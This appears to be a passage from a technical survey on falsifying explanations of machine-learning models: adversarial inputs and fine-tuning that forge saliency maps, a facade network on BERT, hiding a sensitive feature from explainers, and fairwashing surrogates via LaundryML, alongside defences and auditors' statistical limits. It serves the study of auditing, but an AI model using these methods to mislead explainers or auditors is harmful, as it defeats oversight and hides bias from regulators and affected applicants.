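The proof starts from the network's second derivatives, which describe how fast its slopes change. Softplus has a slope between 0 and 1 and a second derivative of at most $\beta/4$. By the chain rule, each term in the network's second derivatives contains exactly one second derivative of a softplus unit, multiplied by slopes and weights, so their sum is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the curvature of $S$, which is the rate at which the perpendicular turns along the surface. Adding up the turns along the route gives the bound.

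In the loan example, replacing the ReLU with softplus smooths the corner, and the maximum curvature becomes $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. The table shows how the gradient map changes when the form goes from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The two inputs still have equal scores in every row.

| Unit | Map before | Map after | Strongest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Infinite |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 71 |
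| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 7.1 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.71 |

At β = 1 the inputs are 0.014 apart, and the scaled gradient moves by about 0.01, which is roughly the most the bound allows. Deep networks will rarely come so close to the limit, because multiplying weight sizes over many layers usually gives a very loose estimate. For ReLU the bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) derive a simpler version that also covers attacks that slightly change the output. If the size of the matrix of second derivatives never exceeds $H^*$, the raw gradient can change by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path between the two inputs.

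The bound suggests a defence called β-smoothing. The auditor computes the map on a copy of the network with softplus units and a β of around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. In the 2019 experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps from manipulated images this way. When they let the attacker optimise directly against the smoothed map, the false maps matched their targets less well, even though the changes to the images were at least as large as before. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, compared with one for β-smoothing.

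The drawback is that the smoothed map explains a different function. An applicant with a debt of 1 and an age of 0 is far from the corner, so small changes in age don't affect their score. With β = 1, the smoothed map still gives age 27% of the credit. An auditor would have to decide whether this is an error or a fair description of a model that uses age in other cases.

### What the manipulator pays

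Changing the input avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with changing the model. But a changed model falsifies the map of every case it handles, while inputs have to be altered one at a time. Dombrowski and colleagues used between 500 and 1,500 optimisation steps per image on their main network and up to 4,000 on the others. A lender with 10,000 doubtful decisions would need to run 10,000 searches and put each altered file where the auditor will find it.

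When the input is changed instead of the model, the evidence of tampering is also in the input. An auditor with an untouched copy of the file can compare the two and find even an invisible change. Without that copy, the auditor has to notice that the file looks or sounds wrong, or that smoothing changes its attribution map suspiciously. A change under smoothing is weak evidence, because the maps of unaltered files change too. The manipulator's main difficulty is therefore staying unnoticed, and newer studies have begun to measure how much effort that takes.

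### An attack without the model

The attacks above need the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a single-step attack that uses only predictions and attribution maps. For a photograph of a dog, the attacker finds the class that the model ranks second, say, cat, and picks the cat photograph that the model classifies most confidently. The attacker then faintly blends the pixels that score highest in the cat's attribution map into the dog photograph. This step takes little computation, but the attacker first needs a collection of images and the model's predictions for them.

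Pesce and colleagues tested ImageNet photographs on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. The table shows their results for a 3% blend applied to the top 10% of positively scored values. Map change is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the size of the original map, so it can exceed 100%. DeepLIFT SHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks.

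| Network and explainer | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, input gradient | 48.9% | 40.1% | 1.09 points | 0.43 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 points | 0.43 points |
| ViT-B16, input gradient | 49.8% | 23.6% | 0.75 points | 0.19 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 points | 0.18 points |

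At equal strength, the attack changes the map clearly more than random noise does on the transformer, but only slightly more on ResNet-18. It also disturbs the prediction more. In all four rows, noise at two to three times the strength changed the map at least as much as the attack did, with no larger effect on confidence, so the attack has an advantage only if it is harder to see than the stronger noise. Pesce and colleagues measured visibility with a similarity formula, not human viewers, and at equal strength the attacked images scored slightly worse than the noisy ones. The attacker also can't choose what the new map will show, so the attack can make an explanation useless but isn't enough to make a biased decision look fair.

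### Sound and CLIP

When the input is a recording, the manipulation has to be inaudible. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) altered 100 recordings to change the Grad-CAM and LRP maps of three detectors that distinguish real songs from AI-generated ones. Their loss penalises changes in the predicted class, and penalises added sound only above the masking threshold, the level below which the music should hide it.

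Kitłowski and colleagues estimated the damage with standard formulas for perceived sound quality. On PESQ, which runs up to 4.5, the masked attack's median scores for the three detectors were between 3.77 and 4.43, compared with 2.76 to 2.84 for an attack without the masking term. On PEAQ, which runs from 0 (no audible difference) to −4 (very annoying), the masked attack scored −0.41 for the convolutional detector, but −2.00 and −2.55 for the two transformers. A score of −2 corresponds to "slightly annoying", so the claim that the changes are inaudible seems justified for only one of the three detectors. They report no listening test. They also give the size of the map changes only as rankings between detectors and attacks, so we can't tell how much the maps changed for a given loss of quality. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than sparse classical or acoustic music, which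 has silences where added noise stands out.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP's predictions are usually explained with a grid showing how closely each patch of the picture matches the text. Their attack, X-Shift, alters the picture so that chosen patches match an irrelevant word, such as "ground", more closely, while the overall prediction stays the same, for example "bench". They call the attack grey-box, but it uses CLIP's gradients at every step. An attacker can compute these because CLIP's weights are public. In a comparison with ordinary attacks, they capped each pixel's change at 4 levels out of 255 and ran 400 steps.

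The overlap between the top patches before and after the image was changed is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, all of which are photograph collections. If both lists have the same length, most of the top patches stayed on the list, about 62% at an overlap of 0.45 and about 93% at 0.87. Changes optimised for one version of CLIP worked less well on others, where the overlap was 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the version they were made for.

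Other parts of the evidence are even weaker. Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004, and take this as a sign that predictions were stable. But in their comparison, an ordinary attack flipped CLIP's prediction while changing the probabilities by only about 0.0015. In their test of which parts of the loss matter, the version without the explanation term moved the map the most, which is the opposite of what they conclude. The study shows that small changes to an image can shift CLIP's explanations, but it doesn't support the claim that an attacker can control them arbitrarily.

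### Training that makes maps harder to move

If curvature makes the attack possible, flatter networks should resist it. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed penalising large weights and second derivatives during training, which adds computation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that simply raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, has much the same effect.

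Training with a large learning rate cannot settle in a sharp minimum. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so training moves away if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. A learning rate of 0.01 permits curvatures up to 200, and a rate of 0.1 only up to 20. This limit applies to curvature with respect to the weights, whereas attribution maps depend on curvature with respect to the inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under several idealised assumptions, lowering the weight curvature also lowers the input curvature.

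They trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and searched for the change to each image that most changed the direction of its gradient map. A sensitivity of 0 means the direction did not change, and the maximum is about 2.

| Training method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
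| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

For ResNet50, the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 means the worst attack turned the map by roughly 6 degrees instead of 35. The explicit penalty did about as well but made training about four times slower. The last row shows a risk of β-smoothing. With softplus units fitted after training, ResNet50's maps were extremely stable, but its accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs, has a mixed record elsewhere too. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that it sharpens maps but can make them less stable in one respect, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps fixes this.

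The larger learning rate does not help with every explanation of a transformer. Many users read a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others, as an attribution map. Softmax forces these weights to add up to one. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate lets attention become more concentrated, which allows an attack to change it more. With two patches, an attack can at worst turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), but if the network can only produce weights near (0.5, 0.5), an attack can barely change them. Replacing softmax with attention that doesn't normalise the weights restored the benefit, but the owner then can't reuse a pretrained model. The experiments also used small datasets, so it is unclear how well the method works on large pretrained networks.

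### Who controls the explained inputs

These attacks fail if the auditor chooses the cases, takes them from a source the manipulator cannot reach, and runs the explainer on them directly. They can work when the lender sends the auditor a file of cases, or when somebody else handles the data first. An auditor can often check a loan application, because income has to match outside records such as a payslip and a gender code can't move by 0.01. Photographs, scans and recordings can rarely be checked this way, and small differences between copies are normal.

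Whether the owner wants stable maps also depends on who the manipulator is. A lender that fears false accusations of bias from its customers has good reason to train a network with stable maps, especially if this also improves accuracy. But if the lender plans to alter the files itself, it would prefer fragile maps, and the auditor does not choose the learning rate. Based on the Imagenette figures, keeping ResNet50 fragile would reduce the lender's accuracy by about six points.

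*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes the reverse attack, in which small changes to a series of measurements make the classifier predict a different class while the explanation stays close to the one for the original class. An auditor who looks for unusual maps could pass the tampered input as normal.

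## What falsified saliency maps cost in accuracy

Changing the model falsifies every map at once, but it can reduce accuracy. Anders and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on small images. Losses were often larger on ImageNet, where a network must distinguish 1,000 classes, but they depend heavily on the manipulation method.

### Fine-tuning a network to draw false maps

The usual method comes from Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They took a pretrained network and continued its training with a loss that has two parts:

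$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

The first term of the loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second measures how far the attribution maps are from the manipulator's target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The network only has to get the labels right, so its individual predictions are freer to change than in the later work of Anders and colleagues, who trained their copy to match the original network's scores.

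Passive fooling makes the maps uninformative. One version pulls the map of every training image toward a fixed target $m$, a bright frame around the edge of the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{D}\,\big\|\phi(x_i) - m\big\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of images and $D$ is the number of scores in a map. The other two versions demote the highest-scoring pixels or move the map's centre of mass, as the input attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues do.

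Active fooling makes the network give a specific wrong explanation. Heo and colleagues swapped the maps of two classes, African elephant and fire truck. They made 1,300 collages that each contained both, and trained on 1,100 of them with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{D}\Big(\big\|\phi_{E}(x_i) - \phi^0_{F}(x_i)\big\|^2 + \big\|\phi_{F}(x_i) - \phi^0_{E}(x_i)\big\|^2\Big)$$

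where $\phi_E$ and $\phi_F$ are the network's maps for elephant and fire truck, and $\phi^0$ marks the original network's maps. The classification part of the loss still used ordinary ImageNet pictures, which they consider essential for keeping the accuracy.

They applied each of these four penalties to three networks, once using LRP and once using Grad-CAM, producing 24 manipulated networks. They computed both kinds of map at a late layer because manipulating LRP was easier there than at the pixel level. The table shows each network's top-1 accuracy, which is the share of the 50,000 validation pictures for which its first guess is right. "Fooled" is the share of test maps that changed enough to count as a success. For the class swap, the table gives separate figures for elephant and fire truck.

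| Manipulation | VGG19 accuracy | Fooled | ResNet50 accuracy | Fooled | DenseNet121 accuracy | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | | 76.1% | | 74.4% | |
| Frame, LRP | 71.8% | 88% | 73.0% | 83% | 72.5% | 27% |
| Frame, Grad-CAM | 71.5% | 89% | 74.2% | 97% | 73.7% | 82% |
| Top pixels, LRP | 71.6% | 96% | 73.7% | 62% | 72.3% | 54% |
| Top pixels, Grad-CAM | 72.1% | 96% | 74.7% | 100% | 73.1% | 98% |
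| Centre of mass, LRP | 70.4% | 100% | 73.4% | 63% | 72.8% | 52% |
| Centre of mass, Grad-CAM | 70.6% | 81% | 74.7% | 67% | 72.4% | 73% |
| Class swap, LRP | 71.3% | 95%, 95% | 74.7% | 34%, 32% | 71.9% | 0%, 0% |
| Class swap, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 1%, 70% | 75.9% | 76%, 88% | 71.7% | 4%, 0% |

The losses range from 0.2 to 3.1 points and average 1.6. Heo and colleagues summarise them as around 2 points, a fair round number, but six of the 24 networks lost more than 2. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses, fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

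A larger drop in accuracy did not mean a more successful forgery. The class swap with Grad-CAM lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 0.2 points and worked on most of the collages. On DenseNet121, the same swap lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and almost never worked, even though $\lambda$ was 15, compared with 6 or less in every passive attack. Heo and colleagues think their threshold may have been too strict here, since some of the maps look partly swapped. They set all the thresholds by comparing example maps with the loss, so the success rates are rough, but the accuracy figures don't depend on the thresholds.

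Overall accuracy can also hide a larger loss in one class. VGG19's accuracy on fire trucks fell from 94% to 78% after its LRP maps were swapped. The validation set has only 50 pictures of fire trucks, so the drop amounts to eight pictures and may be chance. Even a real loss of that size would lower overall accuracy by just 0.016 percentage points.

Fooling SmoothGrad reduced accuracy much more. When Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19 to shift its saliency toward the frame, top-5 accuracy had dropped by about 10 points by the time the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. SmoothGrad averages gradients around each picture, so the manipulator has to falsify them across that whole neighbourhood. But the penalty in this experiment applied to the plain gradient map, and a manipulator who put the SmoothGrad map itself into the loss might lose less accuracy.

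### Hiding one feature from six explainers

The lender's model works on a table of personal data, not on photographs. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, fine-tuned small networks on data of this kind, with a penalty on the slope in a single sensitive feature $j$, such as gender:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

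$\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, $n$ is the number of training cases and $\alpha$ was 3. The penalty uses only gradients, yet it lowered the feature's rank in six explainers, including integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. In Adult, one of the datasets, the network predicts from census records whether a person has a high income. LIME placed gender among the five most important features for about 4,029 people in the training data before the attack and 29 after it. For gradient times input, the number fell from 4,485 to 3.

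In Dimanov and colleagues' results, test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points across ten combinations of dataset and feature, though they describe the change in accuracy as little. Between 7% and 19% of the predictions changed. Since there are only two possible outcomes, every changed prediction either turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The last two columns below follow from that.

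| Dataset and hidden feature | Accuracy loss (points) | Predictions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 2.7 | 10.3% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Bank (marketing), marital status | 2.3 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 2.7 | 18.4% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| German (credit), gender | 4.2 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 5.8% |

In the COMPAS data, the prediction for about one person in ten went from right to wrong. Most of this does not show up in the accuracy figure because predictions for other people went from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened with any extra training, but Dimanov and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning a network without the penalty.

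The low scores for gender suggest that the penalty made the networks use gender somewhat less, rather than only hiding its use, in which case the new maps are partly true. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all measure the effect of large changes in a feature, so a network that is merely flat around the recorded values of gender should still give gender a high score under all three. However, Dimanov and colleagues also trained networks with the sensitive feature held constant, and these were less accurate than the manipulated ones, so the manipulated networks probably still used the feature. The attack did not consistently raise or lower measures of fairness.

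If that comparison is right, hiding the feature reduced accuracy less than dropping it did, which weakens any regulator's hope that the loss will deter lenders.

### Adding a second network

Fine-tuning worked poorly on text. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found in preliminary experiments that it noticeably reduced accuracy. They left the original network $f$ alone and added the output of a smaller network $g$ to it:

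$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + g(x)$$

They call $g$ a facade. It is trained to give every class the same score and to have steep slopes with respect to chosen words. When $g$ scores every class equally, $f$ still decides the prediction, but the slopes of $g$ dominate the gradient map. An output can be nearly constant and still have steep slopes if it rises and falls rapidly by small amounts.

The original networks were versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned for four tasks. In one experiment the facade made the saliency maps highlight stop words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning. The table shows how often a stop word scored highest in the map before and after the merger.

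| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stop word on top, gradient | Stop word on top, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.7% | 92.2% | 14% → 97% | 10% → 10% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.7% | 90.4% | 5% → 79% | 4% → 4% |
| Profession from a biography | 95.9% | 95.5% | 3% → 88% | 3% → 7% |
| Answering questions (exact match) | 77.0% | 73.4% | 12% → 41% | 8% → 14% |

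Question answering is the exception, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points and the forgery was weakest. A second facade, which drew attention to the first word of the text, did not reduce accuracy on that task and reduced it by at most 0.3 points on the others. The merged and original networks gave the same answer for 99% of the sentiment cases and 98% of the sentence pairs, which means that far fewer individual predictions changed than in the experiments on personal data.

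In the biography task, a test of hidden bias, Wang and colleagues had the network distinguish surgeons from physicians. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the network would rely on gender. In the original network's gradient maps, pronouns such as "he" and "her" scored 15% above the average word. After the merger, they scored 56% below it. SmoothGrad's maps changed almost as much, from 17% above to 51% below. The 10-point loss on VGG19 therefore seems to be a consequence of that particular attack, because SmoothGrad failed here with an accuracy loss of 0.3 points.

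With integrated gradients, the pronouns still scored 54% above average, probably because the ups and downs of a ripple cancel along the method's path. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the sentiment network to reduce its own slopes before adding the first-word facade, the first word ranked highest in 48% of the integrated-gradients maps, up from 2% originally, and accuracy was still 92.4%. The same preparation barely helped on the sentence pairs, where the share reached only 6%.

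For images, too, a manipulator can avoid the loss by building the false maps into the network directly instead of training it to produce them. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered the weights and architecture of VGG16 so that Grad-CAM produced whatever map they chose. ImageNet accuracy was 71.592% before and between 71.592% and 71.594% afterwards, a difference of at most one image in 50,000, which they attribute to rounding errors. The accuracy lost in fine-tuning therefore comes from choosing a more convenient method. Avoiding that loss takes extra engineering and changes to the network's structure that an auditor with the weights might find.

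### A false map as a training target

Even ordinary training can produce a false map without an obvious loss of accuracy. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to sort eye images into seven classes, a task that helps protect iris scanners from impostors. The classes were real irises and six others, including printed photographs, patterned contact lenses and synthetic images. The training rewarded correct labels and, with equal weight, maps that matched a target highlighting the edges of the image, which contain nothing useful. This target, called a Salience-Hoax Activation Map (SHAM), covers 28 of the 49 cells in the network's map. The false map is therefore about as spread out as the maps of networks that learned from human guidance, so an auditor couldn't recognise it by its spread alone.

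Over five training runs, the networks with the false target scored 0.9766 on average, and networks trained to match the regions that human annotators had marked scored 0.9723. Scores varied by only about 0.002 between runs, so the falsified networks were, if anything, slightly better. Piland and colleagues label the score both as accuracy and as AUROC, which is a different measure. They did not train a network without a target map, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of target lowered the score compared with ordinary training.

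They then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks toward the SHAM but did not report their accuracy afterwards. The 24 networks of Heo and colleagues remain the better evidence of how much accuracy ImageNet networks lose through fine-tuning.

The ImageNet experiment was a test of their remedy, DiffGradCAM, which Piland and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. Where Grad-CAM uses the gradient of one class score $y^c$, DiffGradCAM uses the gradient of the gap between that score and the average of the others:

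$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} y^j$$

$C$ is the number of classes. Using $\Delta^c$ blocks the softmax attack described earlier, because anything the manipulator adds to all the scores cancels out. On unmanipulated networks, the new maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table uses the same measure to show how much the fine-tuning changed each kind of map. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant that weights each position in the feature maps separately.

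| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.148 |

DiffGradCAM reduced the change by 55% on DenseNet, 76% on ResNet and 84% on Inception, but did not help on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ already did about as well on the first three. Piland and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the rival scores, which reduced the change on ConvNeXt by about a quarter. Part of the remaining change may be normal drift, which they could not rule out because they had no network fine-tuned the same way without the false target.

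An adaptive manipulator could train against DiffGradCAM directly, but they did not test this. The facade gives reason to doubt that DiffGradCAM would withstand it. Wang and colleagues used the facade to falsify maps computed from the gradient of the loss, even though the loss depends only on the differences between class scores. Taking differences therefore blocks one way of falsifying a map, but not every way.

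### Measuring a loss of two points

Suppose a regulator tests the lender's model on its own labelled cases and finds that it is right 75% of the time. The result depends partly on which cases happened to be in the test. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.75$, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points for 50,000 cases and 1.4 points for 1,000. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.4 and 2.7 points. If the auditor somehow knew the honest model's true accuracy, 22 of the 24 losses in the ImageNet table would exceed the margin with 50,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, only the loss of 3.1 points would clearly exceed it. The average loss, 1.6 points, equals two standard errors at about 3,000 cases.

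A regulator may find it hard to collect 3,000 loan applications with known outcomes, and many tests of AI models are far smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test, where a model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of 4 points. The facade's accuracy loss is even harder to detect. The sentiment network lost only 0.5 points, less than the standard error of 0.8 points for 1,000 sentences at 92.7% accuracy.

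Comparing two models on the same cases is much more precise than testing each on a separate sample, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the same cases wherever practical. If exactly one of the two models is right on 2% of 1,000 cases, and they agree on the rest, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, compared with 1.9 points for separate samples. But the auditor needs the honest model's answers to make this comparison, and a lender that has falsified its maps will not volunteer them.

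A related experiment suggests that overall accuracy is a weak test for tampering with training, even when both models are available. In *OVIG* (2026), an attacker altered short stretches of an image network's training to control its behaviour on ten chosen samples. The attack succeeded on all ten, and accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### The honest model that nobody has seen

Even a precise measurement of a model's accuracy shows a loss only if the auditor knows what an unmanipulated model would have scored. Heo and colleagues point out that owners typically disclose neither the original model nor the training data. Without knowing that the original ResNet50 scored 76.1%, an auditor would take a manipulated version at 73.0% for a slightly weak ResNet50.

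Networks with unfalsified maps differ in accuracy by similar amounts. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the images. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that changing only the seed can shift ImageNet accuracy by half a point, even among networks that start from the same pretrained weights. Most runs in that experiment were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). The differences are larger on CIFAR-10, where *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of seeds more than one point apart. Anders and colleagues lost less than that on the same dataset by falsifying maps.

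The training recipe affects accuracy more than the seed does. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the standard ResNet-50 with newer techniques and reached 80.4% on ImageNet, 4.3 points above the network that Heo and colleagues started from. If a manipulator began with the better network and lost the same 3.1 points, the result would score 77.3%, which is higher than the unmanipulated network that most auditors would use for comparison.

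An auditor with the training data could train several comparison models. If the lender's model fell 1.6 points below all of them, the seed would be unlikely to explain the gap. But the auditor would have to use the lender's training recipe, and the lender could supply a worse recipe than the one it used, so that the comparison models score badly too.

A real loss of accuracy can also have innocent causes. A company may have compressed its model to make it cheaper to run. A lender that had actually stopped its model from using gender might also lose accuracy, and its maps would give gender a low score. A regulator that treated this combination as a sign of fraud would accuse lenders that had done what it asked.

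Demanding the original model does not always help either, because there may not be one. The iris networks had the false map as a target throughout training, so no unmanipulated version of them ever existed. A lender that trained its model this way could truthfully say it had no other version to disclose.

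## What a fair-looking surrogate costs in fidelity

A lender can also keep its unfair model unchanged and give the auditor a surrogate that looks fairer. Accuracy can't fall, because the same model still makes the decisions, but the surrogate's fidelity to that model may.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defined fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a machine-learning model respects some ethical values. In the paper's main scenario, a group of people, called the suing group, complain about unfair decisions, and the company has to explain all of those decisions with one simple surrogate model. The law requires an explanation but doesn't specify what makes one valid, so the company can choose a surrogate that suits it. Researchers now also use the word for online platforms that manipulate their auditors, as in *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits*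 (2023), and for companies that give auditors biased data samples.

### How LaundryML finds a surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues measure unfairness by the difference between two groups' approval rates, which I will not need to adjust for anything else.

 The measure takes no account of differences in income or debt between the groups, so a gap isn't proof of discrimination.

LaundryML, the algorithm that Aïvodji and colleagues built, searches for rule lists. A rule list is a chain of conditions such as "if income is high, approve; otherwise, if there is existing debt, reject; otherwise, approve". The algorithm needs only the model's decisions on the suing group, and it looks for the list that minimises

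$$(1-\beta)\, m + \beta\, u + \lambda K$$

Here $m$ is the share of cases on which the list disagrees with the model, $u$ is the list's unfairness and $K$ is its number of rules. The weight $\beta$ sets how much fairness matters compared with fidelity, and $\lambda$ penalises long lists.

Suppose one list disagrees with the model on 8% of cases and has an approval gap of 0.20, while another list of the same length disagrees on 12% and has a gap of 0.05. Lower scores are better. Before the length penalty, the more faithful list scores slightly better when $\beta = 0.2$ (0.104 against 0.106), but the fairer list scores much better when $\beta = 0.5$ (0.085 against 0.14).

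After finding the best list, LaundryML excludes each condition in it, one at a time, finds the best list without that condition, and repeats the process from the most promising result. Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists for each setting of the weights, and the company can then pick the most convenient one.

### The smallest possible cost

A short calculation gives the minimum disagreement needed to hide a gap. Let $p_m$ and $p_w$ be the shares of men and women that the model approves, and $q_m$ and $q_w$ the shares that the surrogate approves. Let $e_m$ and $e_w$ be the shares of each group on which the two disagree. Each disagreement changes the number of approvals in a group by one, so a group's approval rate can't move by more than its share of disagreements. It follows that

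$$(p_m - p_w) - (q_m - q_w) \;\le\; e_m + e_w$$

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.20. For a surrogate to show a gap of 0.05, its rates of disagreement with the model on men and women, $e_m$ and $e_w$, must add up to at least 0.15. With equal numbers of men and women, this lowers fidelity by at least 7.5 percentage points, however the lender divides the disagreements between the groups.

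A fair-looking surrogate loses much less fidelity if one group is small. If women are 10% of applicants, putting all the disagreements on them lowers overall fidelity the least, by only 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 points. The surrogate could then have a fidelity of 98.5% overall but only 85% for women. Putting the disagreements on men instead would lower overall fidelity by 13.5 points.

Out of every 100 women, the model rejects 60, and the surrogate would approve 15 of those 60. Any of the 15 could point out that the lender's rules don't explain her rejection.

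The calculation compares the surrogate with a perfect copy of the model, but a short rule list is rarely that accurate. If an honest surrogate already disagrees with the model on some cases, a manipulator may only have to change which cases those are. The table shows two surrogates that each have 90% fidelity in both groups. "Wrongly" means contrary to the model's decision.

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
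|---|---|---|
| Women wrongly approved | 6% | 8.75% |
| Women wrongly rejected | 4% | 1.25% |
| Men wrongly approved | 4% | 1.25% |
| Men wrongly rejected | 6% | 8.75% |
| Women approved in total | 42% | 47.5% |
| Men approved in total | 58% | 52.5% |
| Approval gap | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The fairwashed surrogate loses no fidelity compared with the honest one. A real rule list may not be able to place its errors this precisely, so the actual loss has to be measured in experiments.

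### What LaundryML achieved

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on the Adult income and COMPAS reoffending datasets. The model to be explained was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. From the lists they generated, they chose the most faithful one with at most half the model's unfairness. The last column below shows the bound for groups of equal size, for which hiding a gap reduces fidelity most.

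| Data and sensitive feature | Model's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity | Minimum disagreement for equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% | 3.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% | 4.5% |

The surrogates disagreed with the models on 9.2% of cases for Adult and 25.2% for COMPAS, far more than the bound requires. Much of this disagreement probably comes from using a short rule list, since even an honest one would make errors. But fidelity also fell as Aïvodji and colleagues gave fairness more weight, so the manipulation caused some of it. An auditor who accepted any surrogate with at least 90% fidelity would still have accepted the one for Adult. The COMPAS surrogate is a poor explanation because it gets about one in four of the model's decisions wrong.

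The chosen surrogates also looked fair when tested with FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions. Gender fell from second place in the Adult model to last in its surrogate, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth on COMPAS. In further experiments on Adult, LaundryML found fairer-looking surrogates for three other kinds of model and under other definitions of fairness.

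A surrogate tailored to the suing group might fail when more people complain. In preliminary tests, Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group. But follow-up work in 2021 found that fairwashed surrogates could still rationalise later decisions about people outside the group. The surrogates also transferred between models, so a company could defend one model with a surrogate built from another, without using the defended model's predictions. A company is therefore less likely to be exposed when it updates its model or receives new complaints.

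### Explaining one decision at a time

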